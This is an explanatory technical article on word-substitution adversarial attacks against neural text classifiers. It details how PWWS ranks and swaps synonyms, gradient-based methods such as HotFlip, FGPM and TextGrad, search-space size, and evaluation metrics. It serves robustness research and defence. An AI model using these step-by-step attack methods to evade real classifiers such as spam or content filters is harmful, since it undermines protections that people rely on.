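# Word-substitution attacks on text classifiers: greedy saliency search (PWWS) and local search compared

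## What a word-substitution attack is and how it is measured

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it can sort film reviews into positive and negative, emails into spam and legitimate mail, or news items into topics. Most current classifiers are neural networks. For an input text $x$, the network outputs a probability $P(y \mid x)$ for every class $y$, and the class with the highest probability is the predicted label.

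A word-substitution attack starts from a text that the classifier labels correctly and swaps some of its words for near-synonyms until the predicted label changes. Researchers call the altered text an adversarial example if a human reader would still give it the original label.

A short real case comes from Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, the paper that introduced the attack known as PWWS. Their classifier sorted items from AG's News, a collection with four classes (World, Sports, Business, Sci/Tech). It put an item beginning "seoul allies calm on nuclear shock" into Sci/Tech with a probability of 74.25%. After the attack replaced "nuclear" with "atomic", the classifier put the same item into World with 86.66%. (World is arguably the better label for a story about South Korea's allies, but the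 attack counts any departure from Sci/Tech as a success.)

The proviso about the human reader is needed because changing a word can change the correct answer. Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, give the example of a model that identifies gender from a sentence. Changing "she" to "he" flips the model's answer, but it also flips the correct answer, so the attack is invalid. Image attacks rarely face this problem because an attacker can shift pixels by amounts too small to see, whereas any changed word is visible.

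Attackers can also misspell words or rewrite whole sentences. *RTD-Guard* (2026), a paper on detecting altered texts, tests only word-level attacks, including PWWS. Its stated reasons are that spell-checkers often catch typos, and that rewriting sentences succeeds less often and changes the meaning more.

### The parts of an attack

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a software library that builds attacks from four interchangeable parts. The goal defines what counts as a successful attack. The source of substitutes provides a substitution set for each word, which contains the words that the attack may put in its place. The constraints rule out altered texts that stray too far from the original. The search algorithm determines which of the remaining texts to try, and in what order. The search space is the set of all texts that the attack can build from the substitution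 sets and that pass the constraints.

Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* that many published attacks differ in a single part. This makes controlled comparison possible. For example, in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021) replace PWWS's search algorithm with local search, which can revise earlier swaps, and keep everything else the same.

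The goal is usually untargeted, so that any wrong label will do. A targeted attack aims at one particular wrong label. With only two classes there is no difference. To steer an untargeted search, the attacker gives each altered text $x'$ the score

$$\text{score}(x') = 1 - P(y_{\text{true}} \mid x'),$$

where $y_{\text{true}}$ is the correct label of the original. A higher score means a less confident classifier, but the attack succeeds only when some other class overtakes the true one. The winner need not be impressive: another AG's News item in Ren and colleagues' paper went from Business at 91.26% to Sci/Tech at just 33.81%.

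### Where the substitutes come from

Most substitute words come from three sources. One is WordNet, a large lexical database of English that lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. PWWS pools the synonyms of all senses into one substitution set, so the set can include words that don't fit the sense used in the text. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example of the review "I highly recommend it". In the sense of expressing a good opinion, the only WordNet synonym of "recommend" is "commend". But one can also recommend that somebody stay at home, and that sense adds "urge" and "advocate", neither of which fits the review.

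Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 words that PWWS had swapped in 4,140 altered news items. They found that 20.2% of the replacements matched the sense of the original word, while 75.4% had a different sense. A program assigned the senses, so these figures are approximate, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

When the original word is a named entity, PWWS also adds to the substitution set an entity of the same type that is frequent in texts of other classes. Numbers count as named entities, although one number is hardly a near-synonym of another. In one negative film review, the attack changed the reviewer's rating from "1/10" to "7", and the classifier then labelled the review positive, as some human readers might have done.

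HowNet, the second source, annotates over a hundred thousand English and Chinese words with about 2,000 sememes, which are minimal units of meaning. Zang and colleagues let one word replace another if a sense of the first has the same sememes as a sense of the second. On three datasets, the resulting substitution sets averaged 11 to 14 words, compared with 3 to 4 from WordNet. HowNet gives more than sixty substitutes for "pie", including "cake" but also "popcorn" and "ham", while WordNet gives none.

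The third source is a space of word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Antonyms also occur in similar contexts, so "fast" lies close to "slow". Counter-fitting corrects this by pulling synonyms together and pushing antonyms apart. The attack then takes the $k$ nearest neighbours of a word as its substitution set.

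Chiang and Lee also checked these neighbours, using $k = 30$. On average, 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 were synonyms in a wrong sense and 1.55 were other forms of the same word. The remaining 27 or so were none of these. Their test is strict because it counts only synonyms listed in WordNet, which is sparse (it has none for "pie"). Still, being neighbours in vector space is clearly a much weaker relation than being synonyms.

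Liu and colleagues illustrate the three sources of substitutes with one negative review containing the phrase "a poor script". The attack replaced "poor" with "short" using WordNet, "needy" using counter-fitted vectors, and "wrenching" using HowNet. In all three cases, a handful of such swaps made the classifier label the review positive.

### Constraints

The raw substitution sets are so loose that most attacks filter the results. A part-of-speech constraint requires each replacement to be the same part of speech as the original word. A sentence-similarity constraint uses a second neural network, commonly the Universal Sentence Encoder, to turn the original and altered texts into vectors, and rejects the altered text if the vectors differ too much. A third constraint caps the share of words changed.

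The settings vary from paper to paper. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of defences, requires a similarity of at least 0.84 and allows at most 50 substitutes per word. It caps the share of changed words at 30% for AG's News, where texts average 44 words, and at 10% for the much longer IMDB film reviews. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) sets the similarity threshold at 0.9, on a slightly different scale. The original PWWS has no part-of-speech or similarity filter and relies on WordNet to preserve the meaning.

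A looser constraint on substitutions enlarges the search space, making it more likely to contain a text that fools the classifier, whatever the search algorithm. A fair ranking of defences therefore requires the same substitution set for all of them.

The human surveys in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) found that, despite such constraints, altered texts often failed to keep the original meaning or looked suspicious to readers. Studies of PWWS disagree on how serious the problem is. In Ren and colleagues' test on IMDB reviews, human accuracy fell only from 98% on the originals to 93% on texts altered to fool one of their networks. Zang and colleagues ran the same kind of attack against BERT, a language model, on SST-2, a dataset of single sentences from film reviews. Annotators agreed with the original label for 66.5% of the altered sentences and 90% of the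 unaltered ones.

Length probably explains much of this disagreement. Reviewers repeat their verdict many times in a long review, but swapping one word in a 17-word sentence can remove the only opinion in it.

### Why an attack cannot try everything

Suppose a text has $W$ words and each has $T$ substitutes. Every position then has $T + 1$ options, because the original word may stay. The options multiply across positions, and one of the combinations is the unaltered text, so the number of altered texts is

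$$(T + 1)^W - 1.$$

A ten-word sentence with five substitutes per word has $6^{10} - 1 = 60{,}466{,}175$ altered versions. Trying them all would take about 17 hours at a thousand queries per second, where a query is one text sent to the attacked model to read its output. For a twenty-word sentence, it would take more than 100,000 years.

Constraints reduce these numbers. With a 30% cap on changed words, the attack may change at most three of the ten words, which leaves 50 texts with one change, 1,125 with two and 15,000 with three. An attacker could try all 16,175. But in a 44-word news item, the same cap permits thirteen changes, and there are roughly $6 \times 10^{19}$ ways to make exactly thirteen, which is too many to try.

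Practical attacks therefore try only a tiny part of the search space, so they may miss the worst case, which is the most damaging text in the whole space.

### What the attacker can read

Search algorithms also differ in what they need from the model. *Learning to Attack* (2020) sorts attacks by this, and three of its categories matter here.

- Gradient-based attacks need the model's internal parameters. From these the attacker computes how the model's error would respond to a small change in each word's vector. Researchers call this white-box access.
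- Score-based attacks need only the output probabilities. The attacker sends in a text and reads off how confident the model is in each class.
- Decision-based attacks see the predicted label and nothing else.

PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) and local search both need only the classifier's output probabilities. PWWS measures a word's saliency, or how much the word matters, by querying the classifier, while some other methods use gradients.

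Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) say in *LBA* that most real-world services do not return probabilities, so they design their attack to use only the label. Developers who test their own model can see its probabilities.

### The metrics

Papers on these attacks mostly report four numbers. The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts whose predicted label the attack changes. Accuracy under attack is the share of test texts that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. The query count is the average number of classifier queries per text. The share of words changed is the number of positions where the altered text differs from the original, divided by the text's length.

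Success rate and accuracy under attack are easy to confuse because they have different denominators. Take 1,000 test texts, of which a classifier labels 900 correctly. The attack skips the other 100, since there is nothing left to break, and changes the label of 600 of the 900. The success rate is 600/900, or 66.7%. Accuracy under attack is 300/1,000, or 30%. In general, when an attack skips the texts that the classifier already gets wrong,

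$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{success rate}),$$

where clean accuracy is the accuracy on unaltered texts. Li and colleagues' figures for BERT on AG's News fit this closely. Clean accuracy was 94.5% and accuracy under one attack was 19.1%, which implies a success rate of 79.8%; they report 79.6%.

If a second classifier labels only 800 of the 1,000 texts correctly and the attack changes its prediction on 500 of those, its accuracy under attack is again 30%, but the attack's success rate is only 62.5%. The second classifier is no more accurate than the first under attack and is less accurate on ordinary text, but the lower success rate makes it look more robust.

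Success rates also depend on which texts are attacked. Liu and colleagues attack only texts of 10 to 100 words, because very short texts may have no adversarial example in the search space and very long ones are too easy to attack. They also count an attack as failed if it changes more than 25% of the words. Their success rates are therefore not comparable with those from a paper that attacks texts of every length.

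Query counts need the same care. Yoo and colleagues average them over successful attacks only, which excludes the texts on which the search finished without success. Li and colleagues also use query counts to measure defence, treating a model as harder to break if an attack needs more queries on average.

Another limitation of accuracy under attack is that it gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. The search space is so large that when an attack fails on a text, a better search might still have succeeded. A guarantee requires a proof that the label stays correct for every text in the search space, which *S-GBT* (2026), a paper on provable defences, sets out to certify. The share of test texts with such a proof, called certified accuracy, is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy.

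## Choosing substitutions by gradient

An attacker who sees only the model's output probabilities must query the model once for each substitute they check. For a 44-word news item with ten substitutes per word, that is 440 queries before the first swap. An attacker who also has the model's parameters can estimate the effect of all 440 swaps from one gradient calculation. These estimates are sometimes badly wrong, and the methods below differ mainly in how much they rely on them.

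### The first-order estimate

A neural classifier converts each word of a text $x$ into a vector and does all further computation on the vectors. Let $v$ be the vector of one word, with every other word held fixed, and let $f(v)$ be an output that the attacker wants to raise. This is usually the loss, the measure of error that developers minimise in training. A common loss is $-\log P(y_{\text{true}} \mid x)$, which rises as the correct class becomes less probable.

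The gradient $\nabla f(v)$ has one entry for each number in $v$. Each entry is the rate at which $f$ rises as that number increases. If a swap replaces $v$ with $v'$, then

$$f(v') - f(v) \approx (v' - v) \cdot \nabla f(v),$$

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Mathematicians call this a first-order estimate because it treats $f$ as a straight slope and ignores any bend.

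A forward pass runs a text through the network to get its output. A backward pass then works from the output back to the inputs and computes the gradients for all the words at once. After that, the attacker can score each substitute with one subtraction and one dot product, without running the network again.

The gradient estimate works well for the tiny pixel changes of image attacks. It can be inaccurate for word substitutions because replacing "poor" with "short", for example, covers the whole distance between two word vectors, and the gradient at the original word may not predict the effect of a change that large.

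A small example shows how this goes wrong. Take a classifier with two classes and word vectors of only two numbers, and let $f$ be the log-odds of the wrong class:

$$f(v_1, v_2) = -1 + 2v_1 + v_2 - v_1^2, \qquad P(y_{\text{true}}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{f}}.$$

The attack succeeds once $f$ exceeds 0. The original word lies at $(0, 0)$, where $f = -1$, the correct class has a probability of 73.1% and the gradient is $(2, 1)$. The substitution set contains one nearby word and one distant word.

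| Substitute | Estimated change in $f$ | Actual change in $f$ | Correct class afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near word, $(0.5, 0.5)$ | +1.5 | +1.25 | 43.8% |
| Far word, $(3, 0)$ | +6 | −3 | 98.2% |

An attacker who trusts the estimate picks the far word, which makes the classifier almost certain of the correct label, when the near word would have changed the label. The error comes entirely from the term $-v_1^2$, which has zero slope at $(0, 0)$. The error is 0.25 for the near word and 9 for the far one.

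A second source of error arises when an attack changes several words. Each estimate assumes that the rest of the text stays the same, so the sum of several estimates ignores how the swaps affect one another. An attacker can reduce this error by recomputing the gradient after every swap, which requires another forward and backward pass each time.

### Picking swaps by the estimate

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, built an attack on this formula. They designed it mainly for networks that read text letter by letter, but it carries over to words. They represent each symbol as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 at the symbol's place in the alphabet or vocabulary. Swapping symbol $a$ for symbol $b$ moves the 1 from one place to another, so the estimated change in the loss $J$ is

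$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}.$$

For words, this is the same quantity as before, because the derivative at a word's place equals the dot product of that word's vector with the gradient. The word-level version in TextAttack's source code computes the gradient once, then scores the entire vocabulary at every position it may change.

To combine several flips, Ebrahimi and colleagues use beam search, which keeps the $b$ best partly altered texts at each step and extends all of them. A search for $r$ flips needs on the order of $br$ forward passes and as many backward passes. Checking every flip exactly would take on the order of $brL|V|$ queries, where $L$ is the length of the text and $|V|$ the number of symbols.

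On a character-level network trained on AG's News, the attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of texts, even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong label. The word-level attack succeeded far less often. Ebrahimi and colleagues required the two words to have the same part of speech and a cosine similarity above 0.8 between their vectors, and they did not replace very common words. On SST, a dataset of film-review sentences, they found 41 adversarial examples with one or two flips, which is 2% of the sentences the classifier had labeled correctly. In one example, changing "good" to "terrific" in a scathing review that praised only the film's name made the classifier label it positive. The constraints left very few possible substitutions, which explains the low success rate at least as much as the quality of the gradient estimate does.

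Ren and colleagues used the estimate in a baseline attack to compare with PWWS. This gradient attack picks the WordNet synonym with the largest estimated effect, while their random attack picks any WordNet synonym. On IMDB reviews, the gradient attack cut the accuracy of a word-based convolutional network (CNN) from 86.55% to 37.43%, and the random attack cut it to 45.36%. The accuracy of a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text word by word in both directions, fell to 14.57% under the gradient attack and 37.79% under the random attack.

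The gradient hardly helped on the other datasets. Accuracy was within two percentage points of the result for random swaps on both Yahoo! Answers networks and on the word-based network for AG's News. On the AG's News network that reads letters, the gradient attack did worse than random swaps, leaving accuracy at 72.14% rather than 67.80%. A likely reason is that replacing a word changes many letters at once, which is an especially large change to the input.

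The formula worked much better in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2020). The paper's attack, FGPM, scores every substitute at every position by $(v' - v) \cdot \nabla f(v)$ and makes the best-scoring swap. It then computes a new gradient on the altered text and repeats until the label changes. The substitution sets contain only words within a fixed distance of the original in a space of counter-fitted vectors. Wang and colleagues set this limit to preserve meaning, but it probably also makes the estimate more accurate, because it rules out the largest changes in the word vector.

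The table compares attacks on 200 AG's News texts. It includes an older gradient method, which looks for the substitute whose direction best matches the signs of the gradient's entries and ignores their sizes.

| Attack | CNN accuracy | CNN time | LSTM accuracy | LSTM time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | – | 90.5% | – |
| Gradient signs only | 72.0% | 74 s | 61.5% | 1,676 s |
| PWWS | 37.5% | 122 s | 30.0% | 28,203 s |
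| FGPM | 37.5% | 8 s | 31.0% | 29 s |

FGPM lowered accuracy about as much as PWWS in a small fraction of the time. Wang and colleagues do not say whether PWWS used their substitution set or its own from WordNet, so the two attacks may have reached the same accuracy while searching different sets of substitutes. A genetic algorithm, which uses only the model's outputs, lowered accuracy further than either (to 30.0% on the CNN) but took about 120 times as long as FGPM.

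### Ranking words by gradient size

A more cautious attack uses the gradient only to decide which words to replace first. Yoo and colleagues tested this by computing the gradient for each word and ranking the words by its norm. The attack then visits the words in that order and queries the classifier to choose each substitute, so the choice doesn't depend on a gradient estimate, which can be inaccurate when the substitute's embedding is far from the original word's. They compared this ranking with a random order and with masking, which ranks a word by how much the output changes when an "unknown" token replaces it.

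The table gives their results for BERT with HowNet substitutes. Yelp contains customer reviews, and in SNLI the classifier predicts whether one sentence follows from another.

| Order of words | Yelp success rate | Yelp queries | SNLI success rate | SNLI queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 92.3% | 344 | 85.1% | 47 |
| Gradient size | 77.6% | 189 | 68.4% | 25 |
| Random | 72.3% | 279 | 82.6% | 30 |

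On Yelp, ranking words by gradient size takes much less computation than ranking them by masking, but its success rate is about 15 points lower. On SNLI, its success rate is 14 points lower than with no ranking. These are the two largest gaps in the benchmark. With substitutes from counter-fitted vectors, both rankings reached 33.2% on Yelp, and in a few settings the gradient ranking did slightly better.

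Part of the problem is that the size of a gradient measures the slope in the steepest direction, and there may be no substitute in that direction. In the example above, the gradient $(2, 1)$ is fairly large, but swapping to a word at $(1, -2)$ has an estimated effect of $2 - 2 = 0$. Masking also ignores the substitutes, but it measures a real change in the output. The order of the swaps matters because the whole altered text must stay similar to the original, so weak swaps made early can use up the allowed change before stronger ones are made.

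Ranking by gradient requires a backward pass, which the count of 189 queries almost certainly excludes, unless the 2020 version of TextAttack worked differently from the current one. Yoo and colleagues ran their tests in TextAttack. Its current source code obtains the masking scores through the goal function, which evaluates the attack's goal, but gets gradients directly from the model. According to TextAttack's *Goal Functions API Reference*, the library also checks the query budget in the goal function.

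This hardly affects the comparison. The ranking takes one backward pass per text, so even if that pass took as much computation as several queries, the total would stay below 200. The averages are a bigger problem because they leave out failed attacks. Masking succeeded on more Yelp reviews, presumably including harder ones that took more queries, and this inflates its average relative to that of the gradient order.

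### Mixing substitutes

The methods so far evaluate a slope at one point and then jump. Another approach lets the attacker move gradually, by allowing each position in the text to hold a blend of several words. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, call their version Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination, or ASCC. If the substitution set of word $i$, including the word itself, has the vectors $v_{i1}, \dots, v_{iT}$, then ASCC feeds the classifier the mixture

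$$\hat v_i = \sum_{j=1}^{T} w_{ij} v_{ij}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\hat w_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{T} e^{\hat w_{ik}}}.$$

The second formula, the softmax function, turns any list of numbers $\hat w_{ij}$ into positive weights that add up to 1, so the attacker can adjust the $\hat w_{ij}$ freely by gradient and always get a valid mixture. The possible mixtures fill the convex hull of the substitutes, the smallest region without dents or gaps that contains all their vectors. Earlier methods used a ball around the original word or a box around all the substitutes. Dong and colleagues argue that these shapes either miss some substitutes or include a lot of space that contains none.

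A mixture of words can fool the classifier even when no real word does. Suppose the far word in the earlier example is the only substitute. A blend of two thirds original word and one third far word lies at $(1, 0)$, where $f = 0$ and the probability of the correct class drops from 73.1% to 50%. Substituting the far word itself raises that probability to 98.2%.

Dong and colleagues counter this with a penalty on the entropy of the weights,

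$$H(w_i) = -\sum_{j=1}^{T} w_{ij} \log w_{ij},$$

which is zero when one word has all the weight and largest when all the words share it equally. The attack maximises the loss minus $\alpha$ times the average entropy, using ten gradient steps. In the example, taking $f$ as the loss, the blend has an entropy of 0.64 and scores $0 - 0.64\alpha$, while the unaltered word scores $-1$. Once $\alpha$ exceeds about 1.6, the blend is no longer worth it. Dong and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10.

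The penalty encourages the weights to settle on one word but doesn't guarantee it. To produce readable text, an attacker would still have to replace each mixture with a real word, such as the one with the largest weight, and check that the label still changes. Dong and colleagues don't need this step because they use the mixtures to train more robust classifiers, which can learn from vectors that don't correspond to real words.

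*TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) returns to real words at every step. The attack keeps one probability for changing each position and another for each substitute there. It draws 20 actual texts from these probabilities, so the classifier never receives a mixture. It then computes the gradients on those texts and uses the average to adjust the probabilities. A language model predicts the substitutes for each position, so they fit the sentence but may not keep its meaning.

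Hou and colleagues compared TextGrad with a greedy attack that used the same substitution set, ranked the words once and then only queried the model. Against BERT on SST-2, TextGrad succeeded on 93.51% of texts and the greedy attack on 87.79%. On AG's News the figures were 74.51% and 60.35%. This is the best evidence here that a gradient-based search can find adversarial examples that a one-pass greedy search misses. Hou and colleagues did not test local search, which can also revise its earlier choices. HotFlip succeeded on 56.07% of texts on SST-2, but they do not say whether it had the same substitution set. TextGrad was slower than three well-known greedy attacks, averaging 3.65 seconds per text on SST-2 while they took between 1.03 and 1.69.

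### Heading for the decision boundary

The large-jump problem disappears if the attacker runs each altered text through the network and uses gradients only to find a direction. Meng and Wattenhofer (2020) do this in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* by splitting the classifier in two. An encoder turns the whole text into one vector, and a few final layers turn that vector into class probabilities. The decision boundary is the surface where two classes are equally probable.

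The attack first masks each word in turn and selects the one with the highest saliency. DeepFool, a gradient-based algorithm from image attacks, then approximates the point on the decision boundary nearest to the text's vector. The attack puts each of the word's WordNet synonyms into the text, runs the encoder, and measures how far the text's vector has moved towards that point. It keeps the synonym that moves the vector furthest and repeats the process with the remaining words. In one case, a single swap of "slammer" for "jailhouse" in a story about a convicted spammer cut the probability of Sci/Tech from 99.77% to 8.67%.

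The method saves no queries because it runs the encoder once for every synonym. Any advantage would have to come from choosing better substitutions, and Meng and Wattenhofer report higher success rates than PWWS in all four of their tests.

| Dataset and network | PWWS | Geometry-inspired attack |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 88.95% | 96.12% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 84.09% | 99.09% |
| AG's News, CNN | 85.95% | 86.49% |
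| AG's News, LSTM | 79.90% | 87.08% |

Both attacks take synonyms from WordNet, but their substitution sets were probably not identical. Meng and Wattenhofer ran the original PWWS program, which adds named entities, and they do not mention adding any to their own sets. Extra entities would have favoured PWWS, so this difference cannot explain why it lost. The test texts also differed. Meng and Wattenhofer ran their own attack on the entire test set, but PWWS on only 1,000 random texts because it was so slow. Sampling error could easily account for the half-point gap on the AG's News CNN, but not for the 15-point gap on the IMDB LSTM.

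It is less clear that the geometry explains the attack's results, because Meng and Wattenhofer also recompute the saliency of the remaining words after every swap, while PWWS ranks all the words once at the start. A fair test of the geometry would keep the repeated ranking but choose each synonym by its effect on the probability. They did not run this test, which would require about as much computation as their attack.

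The success rate of PWWS varied widely between papers. It succeeded on 86% of AG's News texts against Meng and Wattenhofer's CNN. For the same attack and dataset, again with word-based CNNs, Wang and colleagues' accuracies imply a rate of 57%, and Ren and colleagues' imply 37%.

### Gradients in robust training

The main reason to accept a less exact attack is speed, and speed matters most in adversarial training, where developers train a model on altered texts so that it learns to classify them correctly. Wang and colleagues argue that the altered texts must be aimed at the model as it currently stands, which means producing new ones throughout training. AG's News has 120,000 training texts. At the rates they measured, one pass through all of them for the LSTM would take PWWS 196 days and FGPM under five hours. (The PWWS program seems to have been unusually slow on that network. For the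 CNN, the same calculation gives 20 hours and 80 minutes.)

Ebrahimi and colleagues had already used a similar shortcut during training, making all the flips for a text at once from a single backward pass. Training this way reduced the success rate of their letter-level attack from 98% to 69%. They attributed the model's remaining failures mainly to the full beam search used in testing, a stronger attack than the one used in training.

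Robustness to one attack may not carry over to another. In Hou and colleagues' tests on SST-2, a BERT model trained on texts from TextFooler, a greedy query-based attack, kept 49.7% accuracy under TextFooler but only 16.0% under TextGrad. Training on texts from TextGrad raised accuracy under TextGrad to 50.6%, but accuracy on unaltered sentences dropped to 80.4%, compared with 93.1% for a normally trained model.

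Recent work still focuses on training. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* both aim to make classifiers robust with growth bounds, which limit how much a model's output can change as its input changes. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) extends adversarial training to models that score texts instead of classifying them. These include search models, which score passages for relevance, and reward models, which score language models' answers.

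Two training methods use gradients. The first makes HotFlip-style swaps and penalises the model whenever the altered text scores higher than the original. The second shifts the word vectors a short distance in the direction that increases the loss, without requiring the result to match any word. Combining these methods with other kinds of altered text made models more robust than single methods did, in some cases even against the attack that a single method targeted.

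For testing, Tamber and colleagues use the gradient to select candidate swaps and then score each one with the model, so a very inaccurate gradient estimate wastes a query but does not make the attack fail. The search evaluates 256 altered texts per step for up to 512 steps. They found that models can look more robust than they are when the budget is smaller.

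## How PWWS ranks and replaces words

PWWS queries the classifier instead of using gradients. It first tries each swap alone in the original text, then uses the results to choose one substitute for each word and an order for the swaps. It makes the swaps in that order until the predicted label changes, and it never undoes one.

In an invented example, a classifier labels the review "great film" positive with a probability of 0.90. The attack may replace "great" with "fine" or "decent", and "film" with "picture", which makes five possible altered texts.

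| Text | Probability of the positive class |
|---|---|
| great film | 0.90 |
| fine film | 0.70 |
| decent film | 0.75 |
| great picture | 0.80 |
| fine picture | 0.60 |
| decent picture | 0.40 |

With only two classes, the attack succeeds once this probability falls below 0.50. Only "decent picture" gets there.

### One substitute for each word

Let $L_i$ be the substitution set of the $i$-th word, $w_i$. Let $x'_i$ be the text in which a word $w'_i$ from that set replaces $w_i$ and nothing else changes. PWWS chooses the substitute that lowers the probability of the correct class the most:

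$$w_i^* = \arg\max_{w'_i \in L_i} \left[ P(y_{\text{true}} \mid x) - P(y_{\text{true}} \mid x'_i) \right].$$

Ren and colleagues write $\Delta P_i^*$ for the drop that this best substitute causes. For "great", PWWS chooses "fine", which causes a drop of 0.20, compared with 0.15 for "decent". The only substitute for "film" is "picture", which causes a drop of 0.10. PWWS no longer considers "decent" after this step.

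Under the PWWS rule, the extra substitute for a named entity is the most frequent entity of the same type outside the set of entities that occur in texts of the true class. Taken literally, this excludes any entity that occurs even once in such a text, but Ren and colleagues' examples don't fit that reading. For negative film reviews, their substitute number is "7", which surely occurs in negative reviews too (one that they print rates the photography "7 or 8 out of 10"). They describe 7 as the most frequent number in positive reviews, which is probably what their program looks up.

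One negative review opens by complaining that it took the writer three attempts to get through the film. PWWS changed "three" to "7", which if anything makes the complaint harsher, but the classifier's prediction went from negative at 69.54% to positive at 79.15%.

The rule also means that the original PWWS needs a collection of labelled texts as well as the classifier's output probabilities, because the attacker must know which entities are common in which class. TextAttack leaves the rule out of its version of PWWS for this reason, so that version has smaller substitution sets than Ren and colleagues used.

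### The order of the swaps

Next, PWWS masks each word in turn. If $\hat{x}_i$ is the text with the "unknown" token in place of $w_i$, the word's saliency is

$$S_i = P(y_{\text{true}} \mid x) - P(y_{\text{true}} \mid \hat{x}_i).$$

The softmax function converts the saliencies of all $n$ words into weights, and each word's score is its weight times the drop from its best substitute:

$$H_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{S_k}} \cdot \Delta P_i^*.$$

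Suppose the probability is 0.60 with "great" masked and 0.80 with "film" masked. The saliencies are then 0.30 and 0.10, and the softmax weights are 0.550 and 0.450. The score is $0.550 \times 0.20 = 0.110$ for "great" and $0.450 \times 0.10 = 0.045$ for "film".

PWWS therefore swaps "great" first, which produces "fine film" at 0.70. The label is still positive, so it swaps "film" too and gets "fine picture" at 0.60. The attack fails because the label is still positive and no words are left to swap.

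It has tried four of the five altered texts and missed the one that works. The reason is that the two swaps interact. Next to "film", "decent" is slightly less damaging than "fine", but next to "picture" it is far more damaging. PWWS chose between them while "film" was still in place, and it has no way to reconsider. (The local search of Liu and colleagues can exchange "fine" for "decent" at this point, and so succeeds.)

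Because each substitute is fixed in advance, an attack that makes every swap produces the same text regardless of order. In the example, starting with "film" would also have produced "fine picture". The order mainly affects how many swaps it takes to change the label. It affects success only when some partly altered text fools the classifier but the fully altered text does not.

PWWS can make swaps that work against the attack. If every substitute for a word makes the classifier more confident of the correct label, $\Delta P_i^*$ is negative and the word goes to the end of the order. The published algorithm has no rule for skipping such a word, so PWWS still replaces it if the label has not changed by then.

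### How little saliency can change

Saliency plays a much smaller part in the PWWS formula than the name "probability weighted word saliency" suggests. Liu and colleagues emphasize saliency even more by calling the search "saliency-based greedy substitution".

To see this, compare two words $i$ and $j$ in the same text. The softmax denominator is the same for both, so it cancels:

$$\frac{H_i}{H_j} = e^{S_i - S_j} \cdot \frac{\Delta P_i^*}{\Delta P_j^*}.$$

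The probability of the unaltered text also cancels when one saliency is subtracted from the other:

$$S_i - S_j = P(y_{\text{true}} \mid \hat{x}_j) - P(y_{\text{true}} \mid \hat{x}_i) \le 1.$$

Both terms on the right are probabilities, so they cannot differ by more than 1. One softmax weight is therefore at most $e \approx 2.72$ times another. If the best swap for one word causes a drop of 0.30 and the best swap for another a drop of 0.10, the first word always ranks higher, even if masking it has no effect.

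Saliency can reverse the order of two words only if their drops are within a factor of $e$ of each other, and even then the saliencies usually have to differ by a lot. In the example, one drop is twice the other, so "film" would come first only if its saliency exceeded that of "great" by more than $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. A difference of 0.05, which is probably more typical of a long review, changes the ratio of the scores by about 5%. Most pairs of words therefore stay in the same order as if PWWS had ranked them by $\Delta P_i^*$ alone.

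An extreme case comes from Ren and colleagues' tests on Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions in ten topics. For one question, the classifier gave its predicted class a probability of 10.04%, barely above an even split. After the attack, a different class won with 10.01%. When the outputs move by hundredths of a percentage point, the saliencies are almost certainly all close to zero, so the softmax weights are practically equal.

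Saliency would affect the ranking far more without the softmax. Yoo and colleagues describe the PWWS score as the plain product of a word's saliency (the change from masking it) and the largest drop from a swap. Suppose one word has a drop of 0.20 and a saliency of 0.02, and another has a drop of 0.10 and a saliency of 0.30. The second word ranks higher under the plain product, by 0.030 to 0.004, but the first ranks higher with the softmax, because $0.20 \times e^{0.02} = 0.204$ and $0.10 \times e^{0.30} = 0.135$. TextAttack, the library they used, does apply the softmax, so their description is probably shorthand.

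Masking ignores the substitutes, so there is good reason to trust the drop more than the saliency. Ren and colleagues show how each of their attacks altered the review rated "1/10". With the swap to "7" alone, PWWS brought the classifier to 89.77% confidence in the wrong label. An attack that ranks words by saliency alone made sixteen swaps, including "nose" to "nozzle" and "story" to "taradiddle", but left "1/10" unchanged and reached only 50.04%. Evidently, removing the bad rating affected the classifier less than removing many other words, but replacing it with a good rating had a large effect.

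### Counting the queries

For a text of $n$ words, PWWS needs

$$1 + n + \sum_{i=1}^{n} |L_i| + m$$

queries. The first is for the unaltered text, the next $n$ are for the saliencies, and the sum counts one query for every substitute of every word. The last term, $m$, is the number of swaps the attack makes before it stops, which is at most $n$.

The example takes $1 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 8$ queries, or 7 if the program stores earlier outputs, because "fine film" goes to the classifier once during the ranking and again as the first swap. An exhaustive search would have found the adversarial example in 6 queries, one for the original text and one for each of the five altered texts. It uses fewer queries than PWWS here only because the text is so short.

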